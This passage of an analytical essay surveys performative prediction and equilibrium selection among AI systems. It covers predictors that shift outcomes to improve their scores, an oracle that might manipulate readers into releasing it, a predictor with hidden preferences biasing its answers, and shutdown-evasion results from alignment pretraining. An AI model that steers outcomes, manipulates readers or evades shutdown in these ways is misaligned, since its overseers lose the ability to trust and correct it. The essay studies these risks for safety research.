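A forecast of 0.8 never scores best under any strictly proper scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this holds for any accurate forecast that lies between other accurate forecasts. The expected score of an accurate forecast is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The tie, however, comes from the symmetry of the logarithmic rule, and an asymmetric rule could break it either way. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts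 of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The logarithmic rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, although depositors would prefer the lower risk of a run.

A forecaster that maximises its score may publish an inaccurate forecast. Suppose that publishing p makes the probability of some event 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6), so that 0.6 is the only accurate forecast. Its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 0.65 makes the true probability 0.6125, and its expected squared error is 0.23875. The second forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected error is lower because it makes the event more certain and so easier to predict.

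The same thing happens with the start-up. Under the logarithmic rule, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.975, which makes the true probability about 0.944. Its expected loss is 0.232, compared with 0.325 for the two accurate forecasts that tied. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule sometimes gives an inaccurate forecast the best score, even when there is only one accurate forecast and the influence is weak. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.1 from the true distribution.

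Better scoring rules help only partly. For an event with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as we like. These rules are exponential, so they can penalise an error near 2/3 vastly more than the same error near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee has the same defect. Such a rule also selects among the accurate forecasts. The exponential rule favours 0.9 if we apply it to the start-up's success and 0.1 if we apply it to its failure. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate.

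### Would training favour forecasts that score well?

These results concern a forecaster that already maximises its score. They don't show whether training would produce one, but there is an argument that it would. A neural network that predicts well when its own forecasts affect the outcome must compute a fixed point, and training shapes that computation along with the rest of the network. If some ways of finding fixed points lead to outcomes with lower loss, training will favour them, producing a predictor that influences outcomes to lower its loss, although nobody asked it to.

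Training does not always select the fixed point with the best score, as a simple example shows. A program asks a reflective oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above 0.3. If the oracle answers yes, the program returns 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise it returns 0. Always answering no is consistent and has zero loss, because the program then always returns 0. Always answering yes is also consistent but has an expected loss of 0.325. The oracle starts by answering yes half the time. Each round of training runs the program a million times, then moves the oracle 1% of the way towards the answer that the results support. In the first round the program returns 1 in about 45% of runs, which is above 0.3, so the oracle moves towards yes. It keeps moving that way until it almost always answers yes, so it approaches the fixed point with the higher loss.

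The procedure fits the oracle to existing data and never compares them with the data another answer would have produced. Defenders of the argument reply that a neural network differs from a reflective oracle, and that training could still favour outcomes whose probabilities are easy to compute. That may be right for some training methods. But Oesterheld and colleagues find that several methods lead to fixed points, or close to them, without favouring the ones that score well. These methods include repeated retraining, gradient descent that treats the outcome as given, and prediction markets in which each trader is small. Which fixed point a method reaches depends on where it starts.

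A developer could accidentally reintroduce the missing comparison. Suppose a company deploys two copies of the predictor in separate markets, and one settles on predicting no while the other settles on yes. If the company keeps whichever copy is more accurate, it selects the one whose forecasts made the world more predictable. This selection is a problem even if the training algorithm is harmless.

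### Choosing by benefit

We could instead build a predictor that publishes whichever accurate forecast does people the most good. For the founder this is 0.9. The forecast would be honest, but by choosing it the predictor would also be deciding that the company should succeed. A competitor might prefer 0.1, and so might the staff of another company that would otherwise have got the money, so the predictor would need a rule for whose interests count.

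This defeats the purpose of building a system that only predicts, which is to avoid the dangers of a system with goals. Heitzig has the same worry about any rule that the predictor could influence. Choosing among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 means deciding the founder's future for reasons her question did not supply, and a capable system might learn to steer the choice towards outcomes it favours. Heitzig aims to remove this choice but does not object to the forecast's influence, since people consult a predictor in order to act on its answer.

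### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's predictor reports a credal set, a set of probabilities in place of a single one. Let f(C) be the probability of success if it reports the set C. For a single number, f({p}) is g(p). The empty set ∅ stands for giving no answer, so f(∅) is the baseline of 0.4. For larger sets, the example assumes that readers respond to the midpoint m and the width w of the range, and that ambiguity pulls the result back towards the baseline:

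f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

If the predictor reports everything from 0.1 to 0.9, for instance, the true probability is about 0.41.

Requiring only that f(C) belong to C, so that the truth lies in the reported set, is too weak. Both {0.1} and {0.9} satisfy this requirement and no smaller set does, so the predictor would still have to choose between them. The uninformative answer "between 0 and 1" also satisfies it. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the set down. Someone told "0.1 to 0.9" may settle on 0.4 and act on that, which the answer seems to allow.

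Heitzig therefore calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Here C′ ranges over every subset of C, including C itself and the empty set. Whichever subset readers narrow the answer down to, the resulting probability is in C, and every probability in C results from some subset. The set {0.1} fails because, although {0.1} leads to 0.1, the empty set leads to 0.4, which is not in {0.1}.

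Finding such a set is another fixed-point problem. Define

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

so that the strongly self-consistent sets are exactly those with F(C) = C. A larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one and more, so enlarging C can only enlarge F(C). This property is called monotonicity, and a theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a monotone rule of this kind has a least fixed point, one contained in all the others.

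For the proof, call a set C safe if F(C) ⊆ C, and let L be the intersection of all safe sets. L lies inside every safe set C, so by monotonicity F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for every safe set, F(L) lies inside L. By monotonicity again, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is safe and must contain L. Hence F(L) = L. Any other fixed point is also safe, so it contains L.

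Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this theorem doesn't require continuity, and it identifies a particular fixed point. Heitzig's predictor reports that least set. The set is never empty, because every strongly self-consistent set contains the baseline. If the forecast has no influence, f is constant and the set contains only the ordinary forecast, a single number. Swapping the labels "success" and "failure" makes no difference, because the rule compares sets only by inclusion.

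We can compute the set from below by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first round gives {0.4}. The subsets of {0.4} lead to 0.4 and 0.31, so the second round gives {0.31, 0.4}. The third adds 0.23, from readers who settle on 0.31, and 0.27, from readers who consider both numbers. The process may approach a number without producing it, so Heitzig admits only closed sets, which contain their limits. If f is continuous, the process then converges to the least fixed point.

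For the start-up, the result covers the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points above it, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because a process that starts at 0.4 never rises above 0.8. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every accurate single forecast. This set covers the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

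A range with scattered points attached is awkward to tell a founder, so a third version permits only intervals. Heitzig's interval theorem requires that the function g be continuous and never decrease, and that the response to a set never fall outside the range of responses to the individual numbers in it. The least interval then runs from the baseline to the forecast that repeated re-asking would reach. With a baseline of 0.4, the interval is 0.1 to 0.4.

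The start-up example violates the second condition. If the predictor reports "0.98 to 1", the ambiguity lowers the true probability to about 0.941, although any single number in that range would give at least 0.945. The answer is still 0.1 to 0.4, because for any set within that interval, f is a weighted average of 0.4 and a value of g between 0.1 and 0.31, so the result stays in the interval.

### How much choice is left

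Once people have settled f and the permitted sets, the predictor has nothing to choose. But a good deal depends on what they settle.

The baseline, which is the probability of success if the predictor gives no answer, matters most. Someone has to specify what giving no answer means, since investors might ignore a refusal or take it as a warning. With a baseline of 0.79 the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.79, and with 0.81 it runs from 0.81 to 0.9. A predictor with a hidden preference could therefore change the answer by slightly shifting its estimate of the baseline across 0.8, so the scheme still relies on training that rewards accuracy alone. The predictor also has to estimate f for every set it might report, but only the reported set is followed by an outcome that could correct the estimate. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

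The family of permitted sets also matters. The least answer is 0.10–0.26 with scattered points, but 0.10–0.40 if we require intervals. The choice between the least version and the even-handed one determines whether the founder learns that success could become likely. Heitzig regards this choice as a real modelling decision and leaves open which version is better.

An investor who needs at least an even chance of success will turn down a company rated 0.10 to 0.40, but can't decide from a rating of 0.10 to 0.90. If all the investors plan for the worst number in the wider range, 0.10 comes true, and if they all plan for the best, 0.90 does. Reporting the wider range therefore leaves the selection problem to readers, who may not solve it the same way. Strong self-consistency doesn't cover the case where they choose differently, because f describes what happens when everyone settles on the same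 subset.

People make these choices once, in public, before anyone has asked about this founder. That still makes it much harder to favour a particular outcome than if they chose among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 after seeing her question.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

An older proposal avoids the fixed points. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that a powerful question-answering AI could find a message that manipulates its readers into releasing it. To remove the incentive to manipulate, they reward the AI only for answers that nobody reads. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. Otherwise people read the answer, but only after the AI has shut down with a reward of zero. The AI's best policy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, an outcome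 that does not depend on the forecast itself.

Such an AI would answer 0.4 if asked about the start-up. There is only one correct answer, so the AI does not have to choose between answers. But once the investors have read "0.4", the true probability is 0.31.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read a forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people read it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on the forecasts nobody read. For a company that would have made 6, it learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read that forecast. The only forecast that would have come true when people read it was 10.5.

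The arrangement also requires that, when the system hides an answer, users don't ask a second AI the same question. Otherwise, the system will start forecasting a world in which people have read the second AI's answer.

Heitzig objects that the question assumes nobody will read the answer, which is false because anyone who asks the question intends to read it. How much this matters depends on the use. An answer of 0.4 is misleading for the founder, who wants to know what will happen to her company. When the answer hardly affects the outcome, the error is small and the safety gain may be worth it. The two proposals are also closer than the objection suggests, because Heitzig's construction starts from the counterfactual answer as its baseline. Occasionally hiding an answer would be one way to collect evidence about that baseline.

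### Writing the choice down

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that someone must choose among self-fulfilling predictions, and they try to control who does. In their design, Scientist AI, a Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed set of data, and a separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish.

The Predictor treats publication as an outside intervention. It can answer "how likely is success if the Scaffold publishes 0.4?" with 0.31, and there is one right answer to each question of this kind, given the data and the Predictor's starting assumptions. Several solutions appear only when the Scaffold looks for a forecast q that satisfies

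q = probability of the event if the Scaffold publishes q.

If no forecast satisfies this condition, the Scaffold can publish one that comes as close as possible. For the contrary Anna that would be 50%, and once the Scaffold publishes it, she is certain to stay in bed.

Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. These can include how well the Predictor fits its existing data, how closely the forecast satisfies the equation, and whether publishing it lowers the predicted probability of a specified harm. The first two do not favor any of the three forecasts for the start-up, because all of them come from the same Predictor and satisfy the equation exactly. The third might favor one. If the harm is the company's failure, the Scaffold publishes 0.9, but if the company is developing something dangerous and the harm is its success, the Scaffold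 publishes 0.1.

The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it, rather than publishing nothing, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold the designers set. If failure is the harm, publishing a forecast of 0.1 raises the probability of failure from 0.6 to 0.9, an increase of about 1.8 in log-odds.

This is again choosing by benefit, but people write the standard and can inspect it. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of publishing the Predictor's forecasts, so that the Predictor doesn't acquire a standard of its own. The ban applies to the company's decision to deploy two copies and keep the more accurate one. They argue that training will then rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, but the argument relies on assumptions they have not yet established for specific cases, including that dangerous Predictors are rare among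 those with similar training error.

Heitzig suggests the least fixed point as one of the Scaffold's written criteria because it involves no judgement about harm. But the Scaffold publishes a single forecast, and this criterion gives a set. The designers would have to either let the Scaffold publish sets or add a rule for picking one number from 0.1 to 0.4.

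## What the indeterminacy means for predicting AI systems

Two robots meet head-on, and each can swerve to its left or its right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. Suppose each robot learned by practising with a copy of itself, a method called self-play. Each training run then settles on one side by chance, so two robots from separate runs crash half the time. The example comes from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). Someone who knows the robots' goals and skill can list both conventions but can't tell which one a particular robot has learned. There are good arguments for four different answers to how serious this is for predicting AI systems.

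### Does the gap close once we know the details?

An engineer could say that nothing about a deployed robot is indeterminate. It runs a particular program with particular weights, the numbers set by training, and these determine what it does when it meets another robot. The game theorist's model leaves out the weights, and including them removes the indeterminacy. No real machine has a choice of reflective oracles, and even the idealised search for an oracle settles on one once we fix the order in which it tries values.

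This is correct, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. A program can have exactly one outcome even though nobody knows how to work it out, as with the program whose result against FairBot depends on an open problem in logic. The weights don't exist until training ends, so a forecast made years ahead can't use them. The forecaster would also need the other party's weights, which a competitor will probably keep secret. Watching the other party is only a partial substitute because, as Clifton points out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, several models of an agent can fit the same behaviour. For example, a state that is bluffing when it threatens a nuclear launch may so far have behaved exactly like one that means it.

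### Predicting only what all the fixed points share

A more modest defence of the theory is that it still makes predictions wherever its fixed points agree. These predictions can be surprising. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose the lower one, or 2 each if they chose the same. Both agents care mostly about quality, as we do.

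If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, so the other has a reason to drop to 5, and so on down. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and each gets 2. This is also the only rationalizable outcome, so no selection rule could lead rational agents to a different one. We can predict the failure without knowing how the agents learned.

How much the fixed points share depends on the game and the kind of agent. In Stag Hunt they share almost nothing, since hunting stag and hunting hare each occur in some equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, causal agents defect under every reflective oracle. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues, however, treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two exact copies can cooperate. The agents need not be exact copies, because similarity can also come from a shared base model or from separate training that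 arrived at the same strategy. We therefore need to know how agents reason about others like themselves to predict even that they will avoid dominated actions.

### When small details of training decide

Many forecasts about advanced AI deduce what a system will do from its goals and capabilities. If small details of training decide between equilibria, these forecasts can't work in any game with more than one equilibrium. Two hunters with the same payoffs and flawless reasoning can do opposite things because they expect different things of their partners. Making them more intelligent won't make them act the same way if each already gives the best response to what it expects.

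This is the most damaging of the four positions for long-range forecasting, because a forecaster needs information about the specific training run, and a second run with the same goals would need its own forecast. It doesn't make the systems unpredictable once they exist.

### Developers who choose different rules

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) treats the developers themselves as players. Each makes a single move, deploying an agent that acts on its behalf from then on. Clifton sets aside the usual worry about AI goals by assuming that each agent pursues exactly what its developer values. Even if the developers also agree on how to measure the overall result, many different combinations of agents can be in equilibrium and score equally well on that measure.

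Suppose two teams each succeed in training a population of agents to behave fairly. The populations have probably settled on different equilibria, and agents from one may do terribly against agents from the other. Clifton distinguishes this failure, in which both sides play their equilibrium strategies perfectly, from the more familiar worry that AI systems trained with copies of themselves do badly with people because people make mistakes.

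Clifton's example is an asymmetric game of Chicken that two players repeat forever. If they take turns giving way, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. They could instead equalise their payoffs by playing one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. A reasonable designer could see either plan as the fair one.

Agents can also clash because they start from different beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target loses 4 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target gives in only if it thinks the threatener is more than 40% likely to be committed. The threatener believes the target puts that chance at 50%, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target actually puts the chance at 30% and refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had shared an estimate, the threatener would have foreseen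 the refusal and not made the threat.

A commenter objected that the problem reduces to not knowing who your partner is, and that developers who could coordinate that much would build one agent together. Someone replied that developers with different goals can still arrange for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other. Clifton's proposals vary in how much cooperation they need. Developers could build a single agent, agree on a matching set of agents, or agree only on the procedures their agents will use in the most dangerous encounters.

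### Agents trained apart

The robots' problem is called zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a partner one has never trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) relates it to a puzzle in which two friends lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. People manage to meet because some places stand out, but agents in zero-shot coordination don't share any labels that could make an option stand out.

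Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained together through self-play learns to pull one of the nine, but agents from different training runs match only one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. An algorithm called other-play shuffles the interchangeable levers during training. Its agents learn to pull the tenth lever, the only one they can tell apart from the rest, and always get 0.9.

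Treutlein and colleagues found a game in which other-play, a selection rule, leaves a choice open. Two agents each pull one of two levers, twice, and see each other's first pull. In each round, they get 1 for matching and lose 1 for not matching. The first round is a guess. If they match, they can match again for certain, provided they both repeat their first choice or both switch. Either convention has an expected total of 0.5 over the two rounds. If one agent repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −0.5.

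Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 agent pairs with different random seeds. All came close to the best possible training score, but different runs learned different conventions, and some agents from separate runs were incompatible. To fix this, they had each developer train up to 32 pairs, score them with a randomly generated neural network that all developers shared, and keep the pair with the highest score. Agents chosen this way coordinated almost as well as partners who had trained together. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a rule of this kind is optimal for the problem as others had defined it, but concluded that the definition was wrong, because developers who can share an arbitrary scoring network could just as well have agreed on a lever. They thought a natural preference for simplicity might select compatible agents less arbitrarily, by favouring those that repeat.

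The goal, algorithm and skill were the same in every run, and only the random seed differed. The result is what we would expect if details of training determine which convention an agent learns. But the engineer also has a point, because a few test rounds with a trained agent would reveal its convention. The experiment used small networks in toy games, so it provides little evidence about how often larger systems face this kind of tie.

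### Agents trained to different standards of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested something close to Clifton's scenario. In their simplest game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Economists defend three standards for choosing among the possible outcomes, and each favors a different choice here. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach, with 5 instead of 4. Maximizing the payoff of whoever does worse favors Stravinsky, with 2 instead of 1. Maximizing the product of the two payoffs favors tossing a coin between the concerts, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

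A larger version takes place on a grid, where the agents can pick up some coins only together. Always collecting these together gives the highest total but benefits one agent more. An agent that dislikes inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged one collect extra coins alone. Each agent learned to cooperate by its own standard and to punish partners who didn't. The scores below run from 0, when cooperation breaks down, to 1, the best possible result by at least one of the standards. The game's two roles differ, so the rows show the standard of the agent in one role and the columns show the standard of the agent in the other.

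| | Highest total | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When their standards of fairness differed, the agents lost nearly everything in one arrangement and almost nothing with the roles reversed. Some agents had mistaken the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Agents that accepted either standard mostly avoided this, but Stastny and colleagues point out that a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn agent's standard. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other doesn't.

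If two agents each play their part in a different equilibrium, each gets no more than it would have got by joining the other's equilibrium, because joining is by definition a best response to what the other agent is playing. In the concert game, a first player who insists on Bach while the partner insists on Stravinsky gets 0, but would have got 2 by switching to Stravinsky.

The study also trained agents with an algorithm that accounts for how the partner learns and has no explicit standard of fairness. Agents from separate runs all cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there was only one good outcome to settle on. The repeated concert game had more than one. Different runs settled on different concerts, and agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate.

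### Current language models in coordination games

Those agents learned only from their games, whereas language models start with an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing is the same for every developer, and it may contain the focal points that the lever-pullers lacked. Language models are not ideal reflective agents, but Meulemans and colleagues consider their theory a useful idealisation of such models, which predict both their observations and their own actions.

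In a reasoning trace from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a landmark to coordinate. It had to choose between two equally good options, Alpha and Beta, and match another player without communicating. It picked Alpha because Alpha comes first in the alphabet and in the description. Most of the models tested coordinated in this way. *More than Independent* (2026) cites a finding by Ballestero and colleagues that a model matches a copy of itself much more often than one person matches another.

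A theory based only on payoffs, like Harsanyi and Selten's, could not have predicted the choice of Alpha, because alphabetical order isn't part of the payoffs, though someone who had read a lot of English probably could have. This is encouraging for pure coordination games, because knowing the models' training text may be enough to predict their choices without access to the weights. It's less clear what happens when cues conflict, for example when the description mentions Beta first.

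Stag Hunt is a harder case because the safer choice gives up the highest reward. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used two versions in a larger set of games. In one, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If only one player hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag is the better choice if the other player does so with probability above 2/3. In the riskier version, the payoffs of 4, 2 and 3 become 5, 3 and 4, and the threshold rises to 3/4. Across the whole set, models behaved alike in competitive games, but their willingness to cooperate differed between providers and between generations from the same provider. That fits the view that training details matter, and it should worry anyone who expects systems from different companies to coordinate well.

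*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has identical models play a single round, with no history and no way to communicate. This design could show where coordination comes from, because if the models do better than players who randomise independently, the cause has to be something they already share.

Matching payoffs are not enough to justify explaining these results with risk dominance or global games. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) notes that those theories don't establish that language models form and revise beliefs in the way the theories assume. Even among simple simulated learners, the outcome can depend on the type of learner. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings settled on stag, but one type of learner settled on hare and another pairing settled on the mixed equilibrium.

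In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models shared a network and competed as producers in a market. They tended to cooperate when they had the chance, but the results depended on the prompt, the context and the exact model, so a forecast based on goals and capability would also have to predict the wording of the prompt.

Finally, the market could make the selection if users copy whichever model earns most. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) estimated the result for a game in which players contribute towards averting a shared loss. When the whole population played as a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least and so did better than the other players. In larger populations, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk of loss was moderate or high. Copies of that model reach the best collective result, but according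 to the study, neither reaching that result nor being in equilibrium guarantees that imitation will spread a model. When the risk was low, selection favoured Qwen3-235B in populations of both sizes. Removing one candidate model could change which model was favoured.

### How a population settles on a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, observed equilibrium selection step by step in populations of 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, the whole population was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 also reached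 agreement.

The game has ten equally good conventions, so in theory each has a one in ten chance of winning. In practice, some letters won far more often than others, even though single agents didn't always prefer those letters. Given only Q and M and no history, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a fair coin. The bias appeared once agents had a history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. By the third interaction M was ahead, and each success made the next agent more likely to choose M too.

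Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. In Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents.

This complicates the engineer's answer but doesn't refute it. Testing one agent only on its first choice, however thoroughly, would have missed the bias. Someone who knew that histories mattered could have found it by testing the agent on every short history, then used a simulation to predict the winning convention. The models are now old, and the choice of a letter has no practical consequences. We don't know whether current models still have biases like this, or whether such biases persist when one convention has a higher payoff.

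### Models that read each other's programs

The equilibria of program games depend on players understanding each other's code, and for a long time real programs could not do this. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

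Language models are much better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* gave them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

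In the main experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds, in which the agents read their opponent's latest program and then rewrote their own. Agents told to avoid deception often copied their opponent's behaviour and defended themselves against exploitation. Agents told to deceive where it helped wrote feints and attempted exploits, but did not score much better than their opponents. Earlier work with standard learning algorithms, which Conitzer and Oesterheld summarise, had mostly ended in mutual defection even when better equilibria existed. So reading each other's code seems to widen the range of equilibria that agents reach, while the developer's instructions influence which one they reach. Every agent was a copy of the same model, so the experiment did not test how models from rival developers would play against each other.

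*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* lets players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model reads and carries out. Strategies with similar clauses about when to cooperate can then recognise each other, whereas two CliqueBots could not if one had an extra space in its code.

### Training text that comes true

Anna's forecast affected whether she went running. Predictions about AI could similarly affect a language model trained on them. If the training text describes AI systems as deceptive and the model applies that description to itself, the description could become true because the model was trained on it.

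In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Some models got extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behave badly in high-stakes situations. Others got a similar amount of synthetic text in which the systems behave well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios where it had to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as evading shutdown.

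| Training text about AI | Bad choices, topics the documents covered | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to new topics, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't. All the models then had the same further training to make them useful assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Even the model trained on the most text about misbehaving AI ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

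The experiment shows that text about AI influences how a model behaves, but the results give some reason to doubt that this influence creates several fixed points. We can roughly treat the synthetic documents as forecasts of 0% and 100% bad behaviour, which led to actual rates of 9% and 51%. On Anna's square, a straight line between those points crosses the diagonal only once, at about 16%. The curve would have to be much steeper somewhere in between for good and bad forecasts both to come true. Testing intermediate mixtures of documents would show whether it is, and much larger models could respond differently.

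### Gaining without agreeing on a rule

Developers who can't agree on how to choose an equilibrium might still agree to make disagreement less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to do this in 2022, called a safe Pareto improvement. In their setting, people delegate a game to representatives without knowing how those representatives will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, has an agenda on the subject and gives an example we can put numbers on.

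Two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor that will replace both. The first plans to demand a 50% share. The second plans to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off and both get nothing. Now suppose each adds a clause to its plan under which, if both plans contain the clause and the demands clash, the two compete for control without the device. Suppose also that this contest is wasteful and leaves each with 15% on average.

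Both are better off, and neither has lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness. The same clause would have helped with demands of 60% and 70%, and it has no effect when demands are compatible. The two systems therefore don't have to know in advance which demands they will make, which is why the improvement counts as safe.

A better clause could guarantee each side what it would get by conceding completely. The first system would get 20%, because the second demands 80%, and the second would get 50%, because the first demands 50%. That still wastes 30%, but neither side gets more by being stubborn than it would by conceding.

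Whether the systems would adopt such a clause depends on further assumptions. One is that each can bind itself and verify the other's commitments, including what the other would have done in circumstances that never arise. Another is that the clause doesn't encourage higher demands, as insurance can encourage careless driving. A third is that neither system expects opponents who reject the clause to bargain harder because of it. The existing proof also assumes that both commit at the same time, though the Center on Long-Term Risk suspects that this isn't essential.

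The selection problem also returns in a smaller form, because the two sides might insist on different clauses. Oesterheld has raised the deeper difficulty that an improvement on one set of default plans needn't be better than some third plan nobody has considered. A designer could also rule the idea out by accident, for example by giving the system a commitment it can't later revise. Current models may not detect such mistakes, since the agenda's author found that the models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

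### Observations that would favour each position

The best evidence for the engineer's view would be correct predictions about systems that have never interacted. Suppose a developer tested systems separately and correctly predicted how they would behave together, first in pairs and then in large populations. The gap would then come from missing data. If predictions kept working for pairs but failing for populations, we would have to add the population's history to the list of details needed for prediction.

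Testing the view that we can rely on what the fixed points share requires games with a single equilibrium. If capable models choose the lowest quality in Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game under many different prompts, the theory helps predict their behavior. If copies of a model reliably cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma while understanding the payoffs, predictions based on causal reasoning are wrong for those models, and a theory like that of Meulemans and colleagues would predict their behavior better.

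To test whether small details of training determine which equilibrium models reach, someone could repeat Treutlein and colleagues' experiment with large language models. They would train the same model several times on the same data with different seeds, then pair the resulting models in Stag Hunt. If some runs chose stag and others hare, and the split persisted as the models became more capable, that would count against forecasts based on goals and capability. If every run chose the same action, the shared data would be determining the choice, and forecasters could study the data.

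Testing Clifton's worry requires pairing models from different companies in bargaining games with several arguably fair outcomes, and comparing their results with those of pairs of copies. If the mixed pairs do much worse even when the models can talk and read each other's plans, developers have a reason to agree on procedures before deployment. If a few messages are enough to eliminate the difference, the models can settle on an equilibrium when they meet, and developers have less to arrange in advance.
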